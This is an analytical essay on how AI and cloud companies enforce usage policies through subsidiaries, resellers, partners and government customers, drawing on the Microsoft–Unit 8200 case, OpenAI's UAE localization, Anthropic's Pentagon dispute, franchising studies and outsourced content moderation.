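Microsoft's statements support much less than the press has reported, particularly about the Israeli staff. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not mention the departures. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), the Guardian's article on the summary, adds what sources said about the inquiry.

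| Subject | What Microsoft has stated | What the press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Azure | The ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services; the evidence supports "elements" of the Guardian's story | Unit 8200 stored, replayed and analysed millions of Palestinians' calls |
| Knowledge at headquarters | Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes, and the company did not know about the surveillance | Nadella backed the project and called the partnership "critical" (+972 Magazine) |
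| Conduct of Israeli staff | No finding published; the company will review how it handles security clearances | The inquiry examined conflicting loyalties (Davies and Abraham) and a claim that managers were not fully open with headquarters (Globes) |
| Haimovich's departure | He left after four years for a new career path | He left because of the inquiry, and several governance managers also left (Globes) |

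Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026) goes further and presents the staff's lack of openness as a finding of the investigation, but Microsoft has not published such a finding.

The claim that Microsoft moved the Israeli office under Microsoft France is also unconfirmed. Globes reported in May that the office, which had answered to regional managers in Dubai, would answer to France until a new manager arrived. Company sources denied this, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. כביר (2026), in *אחרי עשור באנבידיה*, reports that the branch's technology chief served as acting head in the meantime. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) later gave a different account, stating that Haimovich had temporarily gone to run the French branch. An acting head in Israel could have reported to France, so the May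 report may be right, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Relying on a subsidiary's own account

In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". This is plausible, but the second review also had an advantage, because the Guardian had told Microsoft which unit, kind of data and service to look for. Either way, a review that depends heavily on interviews with local staff is weak if those staff have reasons to keep quiet.

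Responsibility may not lie only with the subsidiary, since a headquarters that profits from a customer can also fail to ask questions. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the partnership over five years. The company maintains that the work concerned cybersecurity and that its leaders knew nothing of the surveillance. After Haimovich left, The National (2026) reported that many people were wondering if he was a scapegoat.

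A company can get some useful evidence of how a customer uses its service without opening the customer's files. Microsoft knew how much storage it was billing for and where the servers were. IHRB also cites a Guardian estimate of 19,000 hours of engineering support for Israeli military intelligence units, worth $10 million. Headquarters could have compared this information with the purpose the local office gave for the work. A lab can likewise compare the number, size and timing of requests with the stated purpose. If its local office says a ministry uses the model to draft letters, but the ministry is sending audio files day and night, the lab should ask why.

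Microsoft's follow-up measures include stricter reviews before national security contracts, periodic checks when political circumstances change, more guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for concerns. The planned review of security clearances most directly addresses what was unusual about this case, but Microsoft has not said what will change. An anonymous channel is little help to an employee who is legally forbidden to disclose the facts. A company could avoid part of the problem by declining any contract whose purpose nobody at headquarters is allowed to know.

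### OpenAI's localization policy

Governments increasingly want AI models that fit their own language, laws and customs. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) sets out how far OpenAI will adapt its models to meet this demand. The policy builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and contains two sets of promises.

The first set, which OpenAI calls red lines, applies to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using its models for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. It promises to protect people's privacy when they use AI.

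OpenAI makes further promises only for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users of these products should have easy access to safety-critical information. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why.

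Albergotti gives a hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asked about gay rights might get a message explaining that the request violates local law. The user still wouldn't get an answer, but would know to look for one elsewhere.

OpenAI's public example of localization is a pilot for students in Estonia that adds local curricula and teaching methods to ChatGPT. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, so it is unclear whether the consumer promises cover it. Whether they do could matter a great deal for history lessons in a country that censors its textbooks, though it matters little for maths lessons in Estonia.

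### The UAE version and its enforcement

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials confirmed that the government would use it. Unnamed sources said it would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT to the public there, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer.

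If OpenAI's consumer product followed a political line, it would break the company's promise about the balance of facts. That promise seems not to apply to a version built for a government. The red lines do apply, and they forbid manipulation, but they don't specify whether a chatbot that gives civil servants only the official view of a protest counts as manipulative.

OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi has since grown well beyond a chatbot. A senior official quoted in Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) dates the partnership to early 2026. On November 2, after the crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the two sides signed agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education. The emirate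 also started a pilot in which AI helps check food imports and officials make the final decision, as Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports. Adnoc, the state energy company, signed its agreement with OpenAI and G42, according to Gnana's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026). It remains unclear whether the special version of ChatGPT is finished or in use.

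OpenAI does not say in its policy who will enforce the red lines. If OpenAI hosts the UAE version and the contract allows monitoring, it can check requests and suspend accounts. If G42 hosts it, G42 would hold the records, and OpenAI would depend on a company whose chairman is the government's security adviser. G42 could host it because it is building a large data centre campus as part of Stargate, an infrastructure project led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

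OpenAI also has a financial reason to avoid a quarrel. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti suggests that Altman may need more money from the UAE.

OpenAI fine-tunes models for local markets, so it should repeat its refusal tests in Arabic on the UAE version before releasing it. Even good results would not settle harder cases, where the purpose of a request is unclear. For example, an official who asks for a summary of what 40 people have posted online may be planning a press campaign or a round of arrests.

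### Claude, Palantir and the Pentagon

Headquarters can face the same pressures when the customer is its own government. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract. Claude also reached military users through Maven, a system made by the American data company Palantir. IHRB describes Maven as software that scans satellite and drone images, flags possible targets and identifies which weapons could strike them.

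In February 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon over new terms broke down. The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic understood this to include fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, and mass surveillance of people in the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that frontier AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that adequate rules did not yet exist. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect shut the company out of military contracts. The government had never given an American company that label. Anthropic sued, with Microsoft's support, and by June a federal court had issued a temporary restraining order.

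Anthropic's two objections were narrower than its public Usage Policy, which bans targeting software and tracking people without their consent. IHRB notes that the military had used Anthropic's technology in lethal operations before the dispute. The earlier terms therefore presumably let the Pentagon do things that ordinary customers may not.

The war on Iran, which began on February 28, showed how little Anthropic could know about how its model was used. Palantir's Maven software helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike,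 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Amodei's two statements are compatible. Anthropic could learn from a contract or a briefing that military procedure requires a human decision, but on a classified network, as on any isolated installation, it would need the customer's records to learn what Claude contributed to a particular strike. Anthropic could refuse to change the wording of its rules, but it could not independently check whether anyone was breaking them.

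### A test for legitimate adaptation

The Estonian lessons and Unit 8200's archive both involved a general service that somebody had adapted for a local customer. Four questions help to separate a legitimate adaptation from policy drift:

- **Approval:** Did the people responsible for policy at headquarters agree to this use in writing, knowing what it was for?
- **Limits:** Does it leave the company's bans on serious harm as strict as before?
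- **Notice:** Do the people who rely on the service know what has changed?
- **Checking:** Can the company confirm, without relying only on the local office or partner, that the change went no further?

A use without the required approval is drift. If headquarters knowingly weakens a ban on serious harm for one customer, it has made an exception and should defend it openly, not call it localization. An adaptation made without notice or checking may still be legitimate, but the company can't show that it is.

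Local law can justify withholding an answer, as long as the user is told that something is missing. It should not justify helping with persecution or mass surveillance, even where a court has approved them. If it did, OpenAI's red lines would protect people only in countries whose laws already protect them.

| Case | Approval | Limits | Notice | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Estonian students | Yes | Apparently unchanged | Yes, OpenAI announced it | Yes, if OpenAI hosts it |
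| Global ChatGPT in the UAE, with legal restrictions | Yes | Apparently unchanged | Promised in each affected answer | Yes |
| ChatGPT for the UAE government | OpenAI is involved, final terms unknown | Depends on the political line | Unknown | Depends on the host and the contract |
| Unit 8200's use of Azure | Of the separate cloud area, yes; of surveillance, Microsoft says no | Broken, if the reports are right | None for the people recorded | Not until a newspaper intervened |
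| Claude in Maven | Yes, apparently by contract | Looser than the public policy | Only in outline | Very limited |

The two consumer and student products look like legitimate adaptations. Unit 8200's archive was drift if Microsoft's headquarters did not know about the surveillance. If headquarters did know, the problem was worse, because Microsoft would have been breaking its public promise. Claude's use in Maven was an exception that Anthropic had agreed to but could hardly check. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would have widened that exception, and Anthropic was entitled to treat the demand as a change of policy.

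The UAE government version can't be classified yet. OpenAI could resolve most of the doubt by publishing what it changed, applying its rule on the balance of facts to government versions, and stating who holds the logs. The UAE might object to the rule being applied to its version, and that objection would be informative too.

### Whether a vendor should police a government

The argument for policing starts with the people affected, who have no contract with any of the parties. A Palestinian whose calls Unit 8200 stored could not complain to Microsoft as a customer and had little hope of influencing the Israeli government. IHRB relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should use whatever influence it has to prevent harm and consider ending the relationship if it has too little. There is also a legal risk, as Israel's Justice Ministry warned in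 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

Smith argued more simply that Microsoft is a company and decides what to sell. On this view, a vendor that refuses to support mass surveillance does not overrule a government, which is still free to build its own system or find another supplier.

The opposing argument is that elections, courts and parliaments should control an army, not software companies. A vendor answers to its owners and usually sees only part of the facts. Several Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that the call archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks, a claim Microsoft could not have checked without reading the data. An army also cannot plan around a tool that its supplier may switch off during a war. The demand for "any lawful use" would leave the limits to the law, which applies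 equally to every supplier.

This argument is strong where the law is clear and someone independent enforces it. It is much weaker for surveillance of people who cannot vote for the government watching them, or for weapons that lawmakers have not yet regulated.

Policing government customers may also achieve little, because a government that expects one vendor to enforce its rules can choose another that has given up some of its power to do so. Globes reports that Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that those companies' contracts are believed to make it hard for them to cancel. Refusing may have more effect with frontier models, because few companies make them, but the supply-chain designation shows that a lab that refuses can lose far more than one contract.

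A vendor can reasonably set a few limits before it signs, and leave if it has good evidence that the customer has broken them. It should not claim to supervise operations it cannot see. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israel asked Microsoft for emergency help in rescuing hostages, and Microsoft judged some requests individually and refused some of them. But Microsoft knew what each request was for, and a lab whose model runs on a classified network may not.

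For such networks, the lab and the government could agree on an outside auditor with a security clearance, who would read the logs and tell the lab only whether the customer had kept to the contract. Headquarters would learn no secrets, and local employees would not have to choose between their employer and their country. If a government rejects this arrangement, the lab should assume that the model's own refusals will be the only enforcement of its rules there, and decide on that basis whether to sell.

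## What franchising shows about incentives and inspections

Most resellers are ordinary businesses without government backing, and they usually break a lab's rules because following them costs money. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in franchising, where a brand owner (the franchisor) lets an independent business (the franchisee) run an outlet under its name. Many chains also run some outlets themselves, so researchers can compare owners and employees under the same rules.

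### The franchise bargain

An American fast-food franchisee usually pays $10,000 to $50,000 upfront and then a share of its revenue, typically around 6% (Ji and Weil, 2009, *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior*). In return, it gets a known name and a proven way of doing business. The franchisor gets an outlet it did not have to pay for, run by someone who has good reason to work hard because they keep the profits.

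Franchising is vulnerable to free-riding because customers judge the whole chain by each outlet. An owner who cuts corners keeps all the savings but bears only a small part of the damage to the brand. Suppose a chain has 100 separately owned outlets, and one owner saves $10,000 a year by cleaning less. This creates a 2% chance of a food-poisoning scandal that would cost every outlet $20,000. The expected loss is $400 for that owner and $40,000 for the chain as a whole.

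Expected cost to that outlet: 0.02 × $20,000 = $400

Expected cost to the whole chain: 0.02 × $20,000 × 100 = $40,000

The owner gains $9,600, but the chain as a whole loses $30,000. Someone who owned more than 25 of the outlets would bear over $10,000 of the expected cost, so they would do better to keep cleaning. A small reseller of Claude is like the owner of one outlet. It saves money by not asking who its clients are, but Anthropic bears most of the damage if one of them carries out an attack.

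### Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles

In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) looked for free-riding in 127,111 inspections of 24,304 Los Angeles restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998. County inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, taking off 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. At first, diners rarely saw the scores, and inspectors could not impose fines. In January 1998, after a television station had filmed dirty kitchens with a hidden camera, the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows.

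Before hygiene grades were posted, franchised outlets scored about 0.7 points lower than company-owned outlets of the same chain, after adjustment for location and other differences. The gap was small overall but much larger at Burger King, where franchised outlets averaged 4.89 points lower, without adjustment. After the grades were posted, the Burger King gap shrank to 0.1 points. Cleaning should cost the same whoever owns the outlet, so Jin and Leslie conclude that franchisees had been relying on the brand's reputation, and that grading each outlet stopped this.

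Some of the study's evidence doesn't fit the theory. While the scores were still private, 34 outlets passed from franchisees to the chain, and their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts. But the average rose even more, from 78.9 to 83.2, at the 20 outlets that passed from the chain to franchisees. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind tend to improve what they have just bought. Chain restaurants also scored 3.7 points higher than comparable independent ones, so free-riding cancelled only part of the benefit of belonging to a chain.

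Restaurant chains with a larger share of their American outlets in Los Angeles had better hygiene scores there, which Jin and Leslie attribute to cheaper supervision. For the same reason, a lab's only reseller in a distant country is likely to get the least attention, even if its clients are as risky as other resellers' clients.

### Wages in fast-food restaurants

Diners care about hygiene because they eat the food, but they rarely know whether the person serving it got the minimum wage. Ji and Weil examined 1,768 federal investigations of outlets of the 20 largest American fast-food brands between 2001 and 2005. Investigators calculated back wages, the difference between what the law required and what the employer had paid. After adjusting for brand, location, size and other factors, Ji and Weil estimated that franchised outlets owed $4,265 more in back wages per investigation than company-owned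 ones.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The unadjusted gap was only about $1,022, so the larger figure depends heavily on the statistical model. About 95% of the outlets were franchised, leaving only around 90 company-owned ones for comparison. Investigators also chose many of the outlets because they expected violations or had received complaints. The published version, *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (Ji and Weil, 2015), again found far more violations at franchised outlets and attributed the difference to incentives inside the companies.

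In the 2009 draft, franchisees of every size except the very largest owed much more than company-owned outlets. The very largest each owned many outlets, so the exception fits the cleaning example, in which a large owner bears more of the damage it causes.

Franchisors did little about the problem and concentrated on what customers notice. Their contracts set strict rules on operating methods, trademarks and record-keeping, but left franchisees responsible for obeying labour law, and franchisors did not explicitly monitor or punish violations.

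A lab's usage policy is more like wage law than hygiene rules, because customers are unlikely to notice violations. A reseller's clients will complain to the lab about slow support, but they will probably never know if the reseller fails to screen its other clients, and the people who could get hurt are not customers at all. Public grades for resellers would therefore work less well than hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and some buyers might even look for the reseller with the lowest grade because it would be less likely to screen them.

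### Chains that run both kinds of outlet

In a 1997 study of five large American restaurant chains, Jeffrey Bradach described the benefits of running both company-owned and franchised outlets. Managers used each type's results as a benchmark for the other, and franchisees accepted a new method more readily when the chain's own outlets had already shown that it worked. Bradach relied mainly on fieldwork, so the study is better at explaining how chains used these comparisons than at measuring how much they gained.

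Company ownership does not always produce better results. *The Rational of Plural Forms*, by Chabaud, Lavit d'Hautefort and Saussier, compared 150 units of a French chain. The company-owned units seemed to have better quality and finances, but the result reversed once the researchers accounted for each unit's characteristics. Company-owned units did respond faster to changes the franchisor imposed. A lab should expect a similar difference when it adds a prohibition. Its own sales staff may apply it within days, while an otherwise very good independent reseller takes months.

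A newer study casts doubt on the idea that owners with a reputation to protect will behave well. In Food Manufacturing's *Who Owns That Restaurant*, two professors describe their analysis of 1,492 quick-service restaurants in the southeastern United States. Family-owned franchises had more health code violations, although the professors had expected fewer because families often put reputation ahead of short-term profit.

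A lab that sells directly already has the equivalent of a company-owned outlet to compare resellers against. If it suspends five in every thousand of its own business customers each year and a reseller with similar clients suspends none, the lab should check whether the reseller is enforcing the policy, although the reseller's clients may be unusually honest.

### Manuals, inspections and mystery shoppers

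Franchisors start with an operations manual, which turns general standards into instructions such as how long cooked food may stay on a counter. An AI usage policy is much less specific. A manual for AI resellers would list the documents a new client has to provide, the changes in a client's business that require a new check, and the person at the lab to call about a suspicious client.

Announced inspections show whether an outlet can meet the standard when it tries. They are good for checking records and training, and they let the owner prepare questions. Unannounced inspections show what happens on an ordinary day. Chains also send mystery shoppers, people who pose as customers and report on what they were served.

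Mystery shopping suits AI resale particularly well because it needs neither the reseller's cooperation nor a right of audit. The lab could have a tester apply for access for a company whose majority owner is in Shanghai, and see whether the reseller asks about ownership. Another tester could ask a salesperson how to get the filters switched off. Only test purchases show how staff treat a suspicious customer who is willing to pay, though technical tests can reveal whether the reseller is serving the right model.

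Franchisors need several penalties between a warning and ending the contract, because a franchisor that can only terminate will ignore most breaches. They might first require retraining, then charge for extra inspections, then refuse permission to open another outlet. A lab could withhold a reseller's discounts, stop it from adding clients, or delay its access to the newest model.

### How large a penalty has to be

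A reseller that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. The penalty therefore has to satisfy this condition:

penalty > gain ÷ chance of detection

Suppose the integrator in Seoul can earn an extra $200,000 a year by serving clients it should turn away, and the lab has a 10% chance of finding out. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $200,000 ÷ 0.10 = $2 million, counting everything the integrator would lose if caught, including future business.

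More inspections reduce the penalty needed. If each unannounced inspection has a separate 10% chance of exposing the breach, the figures are:

| Inspections a year | Chance that at least one exposes the breach | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $2,000,000 |
| 2 | 19% | about $1,053,000 |
| 4 | 34% | about $582,000 |
| 12 | 72% | about $279,000 |

Going from one inspection to four lowers the necessary penalty by about $1.4 million, but adding eight more lowers it by only another $300,000. Improving inspections can reduce the penalty more than adding them, since a single inspection with a 50% chance of exposing the breach would bring it down to $400,000.

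Wage enforcement in fast food falls far short of this condition. Ji and Weil estimated a 0.76% chance that federal investigators would visit an outlet of a top-20 chain in a given year. To deter an outlet from underpaying its staff by $1,000 a year, the penalty would have to exceed about $131,600, even if investigators caught every violation at the outlets they visited. An employer who was caught owed the $1,000 in back pay and might owe another $1,000 in damages, with further penalties for repeat or serious violations. The expected cost of a first offence was about $15.

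Yet about 60% of the investigated outlets had no minimum-wage or overtime violations. Many owners evidently obey the law for other reasons, or overestimate the risk. Ji and Weil also found that outlets complied better when investigators had recently visited more restaurants in the same area. A lab should therefore tell all its resellers that it carries out audits and test purchases, without naming the companies it has checked.

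Finding a large enough penalty is harder. American and English courts often refuse to enforce a contractual fine that is out of proportion to the harm, so a lab can't just write a $2 million fine into the contract. It has to rely mostly on what the reseller would lose if the relationship ended. At a 10% chance of detection, the risk of losing a year's Claude business, worth $2 million to the integrator, would only just offset the gain. If the integrator expected to keep the business for five years, it would be risking $10 million, ignoring interest, and a detection rate just above 2% would be enough to outweigh the gain.

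Resellers with long, profitable contracts have more reason to follow a lab's safety policies because they lose more if the lab ends the contract. A lab that cuts their margins or replaces them every year weakens that threat. A franchisee also has money tied up in an outlet that it may not recover, while a software reseller may have invested little more than staff training. A deposit that the lab returns when the contract ends in good order would give a new reseller something to lose from the first day.

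### When control creates liability

Franchisors have a legal reason not to supervise too closely. Under vicarious liability, one party can be responsible for another's wrongdoing, and a court is more likely to hold a franchisor responsible if it controls how an outlet works. Under a related doctrine, a court can treat two companies as joint employers of the same staff. A franchisor that inspects every week and tells managers whom to discipline may prevent more harm, but it may also have to pay for any harm that still occurs.

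Nobody knows exactly how strongly franchisors would react to more liability. In a survey for the International Franchise Association, which represents the industry, Oxford Economics (2025) asked franchisees about a US joint-employer rule. Of those surveyed, 22% expected franchisors to take more control of their operations, 21% expected them to become less involved and offer less support, including help with compliance, and 38% did not know. These answers are expectations from people with a stake in the rule.

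In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), an employee of a franchised outlet accused a manager of harassment. California's Supreme Court held that Domino's was not liable, because its detailed standards for running the business did not amount to control over the hiring, supervision and discipline of the outlet's staff. A franchisor can therefore set and inspect standards without becoming the staff's employer, at least in California.

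*Franchisor Power as Employment Control*, an article in the California Law Review, takes the opposite approach, arguing that labour laws often achieve their purpose only if the franchisor shares responsibility for wages and working conditions. On this view, franchisors should face more liability, because a franchisor that has to pay for violations anyway gains nothing by ignoring them. The danger is that it will respond by cutting its support and stating in writing that it controls nothing.

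Labs face a weaker version of this dilemma. The EU and state laws already put most duties on the lab, and exercising less control over a reseller does not remove them. The outcome of a private lawsuit by someone harmed by the reseller's client would be less predictable. The safest course is for the lab to control the service and let the reseller manage its own staff. The lab can require a check of every client and refuse those that fail, but it need not decide which employee does the check or what happens to an employee who does it badly.

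### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask of partners

AI companies are building partner networks quickly. Anthropic launched its network in March 2026 with $100 million, and more than 40,000 firms had applied by June, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026). OpenAI (2026) followed with $150 million and a plan to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year. Many partners install and adapt models rather than resell them, but OpenAI's programme also includes enterprise resellers, according to Channel Dive.

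Each company sorts its partners into tiers, which bring benefits and help customers choose. Anthropic's lowest full tier requires 10 certified staff, 2 joint customers using Claude in production and 1 published customer story. The top tier requires 1,000, 100 and 15, plus a joint business plan. None of these requirements measures whether the customers obeyed the Usage Policy. Anthropic checks the numbers every quarter but normally demotes a partner only at the end of the year, after 90 days' notice. This schedule is fair to firms that lose a few certified staff, but it would be far too slow as a penalty for a policy breach.

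| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises a partner's tier | Certified staff, live customers, published stories | Sales, technical skill, joint selling, deployments | Skills, experience and customer results, with sales thresholds |
| Audit | Books and records, after notice | None mentioned in the announcement | Books and records, after notice |
| Response to a policy breach | Immediate termination if the breach creates a material risk | None mentioned in the announcement | Immediate cut-off of the customer, and termination of the partner |
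| General limit on damages | $50,000 | None mentioned in the announcement | 12 months' payments for the product concerned |

Google reportedly requires $20 million in jointly sold contracts for its highest partner tier and $2 million for the one below (CRN Australia, *Google Cloud’s new three-tiering system brings mixed reviews from partners*). OpenAI's partner chief, Colleen Kapase, expects to add customer satisfaction to her company's criteria over time (CRN, *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*). Satisfaction is worth measuring, but a client that wants weak checks will be satisfied with a reseller that provides them. The programmes reward what customers notice, much as the fast-food franchisors did.

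The contracts cover the rules in more detail. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* requires partners to follow the Usage Policy and the Supported Regions Policy in their work for the programme. It also lets Anthropic or its auditors examine a partner's relevant records to verify compliance, which Anthropic's ordinary customer terms do not. Partners must report a change of control within 30 days, so Anthropic would learn of a takeover by a Shanghai investor. But the audit covers the partner's records, not its clients' prompts, and Anthropic must give reasonable notice, so the partner knows about the inspection in advance.

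The $50,000 limit would be too low to deter the integrator in Seoul. Even if Anthropic were certain to detect the breach, the integrator could pay $50,000 and keep $150,000 of its $200,000 gain. The limit does not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct or the duty to cover outsiders' claims, so a reseller that knowingly served barred clients could owe much more, though a careless one probably would not. The agreement also gives partners no right to resell Claude, so an authorised reseller needs a separate contract, in which Anthropic could set a higher limit.

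Google publishes a contract written specifically for resellers, and its New Zealand version is the best model of the three. It covers Google's cloud products in general, but several clauses would solve problems that AI labs have:

- **Client contracts:** The reseller must sign an enforceable contract with each client before ordering, keep a copy and show it to Google on request. It must enforce these contracts at least as diligently as those for its own products.
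- **Barred clients:** The reseller may not keep a client that engages in behaviour Google's terms prohibit. Google can cut off that client immediately without suspending the others.
- **Further resale:** The reseller may sell on only to companies in Google's directory of authorised resellers.
- **Contact details:** Google receives contact details for every client and promises not to use the reseller's confidential information to take over the sale.
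- **Transfers:** If Google ends the contract, it can move a client's account to another reseller or to itself, if that is what the client wants.

The transfer clause makes the threat of termination much more believable, because a lab could drop an integrator without cutting off clients who did nothing wrong. Google can also terminate immediately after a third material breach, even if the reseller fixed the first two, so a reseller can't keep breaching the agreement and fixing it each time.

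OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* are also a useful model. They require suppliers to link every privileged action on their systems to a named person. If a lab required the same of resellers, an auditor could find out which employee had loosened a client's filter, and when.

### Partners a lab cannot afford to lose

A franchisor can usually survive losing one franchisee. The comparison fails for the largest cloud providers because AI labs depend on them for more than sales. AWS, Google and Microsoft supply much of the computing power that labs use to train and run their models. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

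Suppose a lab earns $3 billion a year through one cloud provider, and the provider's slow handling of flagged accounts causes harm that the lab values at $50 million. Ending the contract would cost the lab sixty times as much as the breach, plus the expense of finding new servers. The provider can work this out too, so it has little reason to take a threat to end the contract seriously.

Customers may also be more loyal to the cloud provider than to the AI lab. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, describes the firm as "all in on AWS" but "model-agnostic" in CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*. If Claude disappeared from Bedrock, a firm like that could move its clients to OpenAI's models on the same platform, whereas McDonald's customers don't expect a McDonald's to sell Burger King's food.

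Cloud providers are less tempted to free-ride than a small reseller is. They have their own reputations to protect, and as investors they lose money if the lab's value falls. Because they are large, they also bear much more of the harm from their own carelessness, as the owner of dozens of restaurants does. The greater risk is that a cloud provider will sincerely disagree with the lab about how much checking is worth paying for, and that the lab will have no way to make it do more.

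A threat to impose a smaller sanction is more believable than a threat of termination. A lab that sells through three cloud providers could release its next model a month later on the one that had missed its review deadlines. The lab's loss would be modest because many customers could use the other two in the meantime. The lab and the provider could agree in advance on the deadlines and on an outside auditor to check whether they were met. The delay would then be automatic, and the lab would not have to start a dispute with a provider that is also an investor. The best time to negotiate these terms is before a new model launches, when the provider wants something that only the lab can supply.

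## What outsourced content moderation shows about applying one policy alike

A lab and a cloud provider can easily check whether reviewers met a deadline, but it is much harder to check whether they reached the verdicts the lab would have reached. Social media companies have struggled with this for longer than AI labs have. They pay contractors to do much of their content moderation (deciding which posts stay online), and they want reviewers in India, Ireland and Arizona to treat the same post the same way.

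Facebook is the best-documented case. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that 15,000 people reviewed posts on Facebook and Instagram. Most worked for contractors such as Accenture and Genpact, at more than 20 sites. Users and software reported over three million items a day on Facebook alone. In 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg conceded that moderators got more than one decision in ten wrong. Barrett calculates that they would make 300,000 mistakes a day if they reviewed all three million items.

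### From a public rule to a decision

Newton (2019), in *The Trauma Floor*, describes how Facebook's rules reached moderators in Phoenix, where about 1,000 people worked for a contractor called Cognizant:

1. Facebook wrote the public Community Standards and a longer set of internal guidelines.
2. A 15,000-word document called Known Questions added rulings on difficult points. Facebook later merged it into the guidelines.
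3. Official changes usually arrived every other Wednesday, and smaller clarifications almost daily.
4. Cognizant trained its staff and managed their work.
5. A moderator decided, often in under 30 seconds, whether a post broke a rule, and then chose which rule.

The guidelines were specific because Facebook wanted to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. From January 2019, for example, a post declaring hatred of all men broke the rules unless the writer mentioned a recent break-up. Rules like this are easier to apply consistently, but they change often. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because Facebook's internal message feed showed them an outdated instruction first.

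Contractors also made up rules. Moderators said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. When the standards did not explicitly cover erotic asphyxiation, a team leader decided to allow images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A moderator at another company would have had no way of knowing about this rule, so Cognizant had created policy drift by not asking Facebook.

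Training seems to have varied too. A former moderator in Dublin, who started in 2017, told Barrett that he got eight days of training, mostly slides. Newton's interviewees in Phoenix described about four weeks. Facebook may have lengthened the training after 2017, but a company that wants its rules applied consistently should at least know how long each contractor spends teaching them.

### What an accuracy score measures

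A moderator in Phoenix made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random for an audit. Another Cognizant employee reviewed these decisions, and Facebook staff checked some of the auditor's verdicts. The target was 95% accuracy, and the site was at about 92% when Newton wrote. Cognizant's Tampa site regularly missed its 98% target, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

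About 55 audited decisions a week are weak evidence of one moderator's accuracy. Suppose a moderator makes the right decision 97% of the time, and the auditor is never wrong. Three errors in 55 audited decisions would give a score of 94.5%, just below the 95% target. The chance of three or more errors is about 23%, so this moderator would miss the target by chance nearly one week in four. The audits are much better for judging a whole site, because 1,000 moderators would produce about 55,000 audited decisions a week.

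A moderator Newton calls Miguel said, "Accuracy is only judged by agreement." A larger sample would not fix this problem. If Miguel and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct in his score. Cognizant, which employed both of them, also had an interest in high scores.

Moderators could dispute an auditor's verdict, and many did. Clifford Jeudy, who worked in Tampa, estimated that he got about two-thirds of the errors marked against him overturned. Perhaps the auditors there were often wrong, but they may also have given in to pressure. An auditor in Phoenix told Newton that moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up. When a score changes this much on appeal, it depends partly on how hard the moderator argues.

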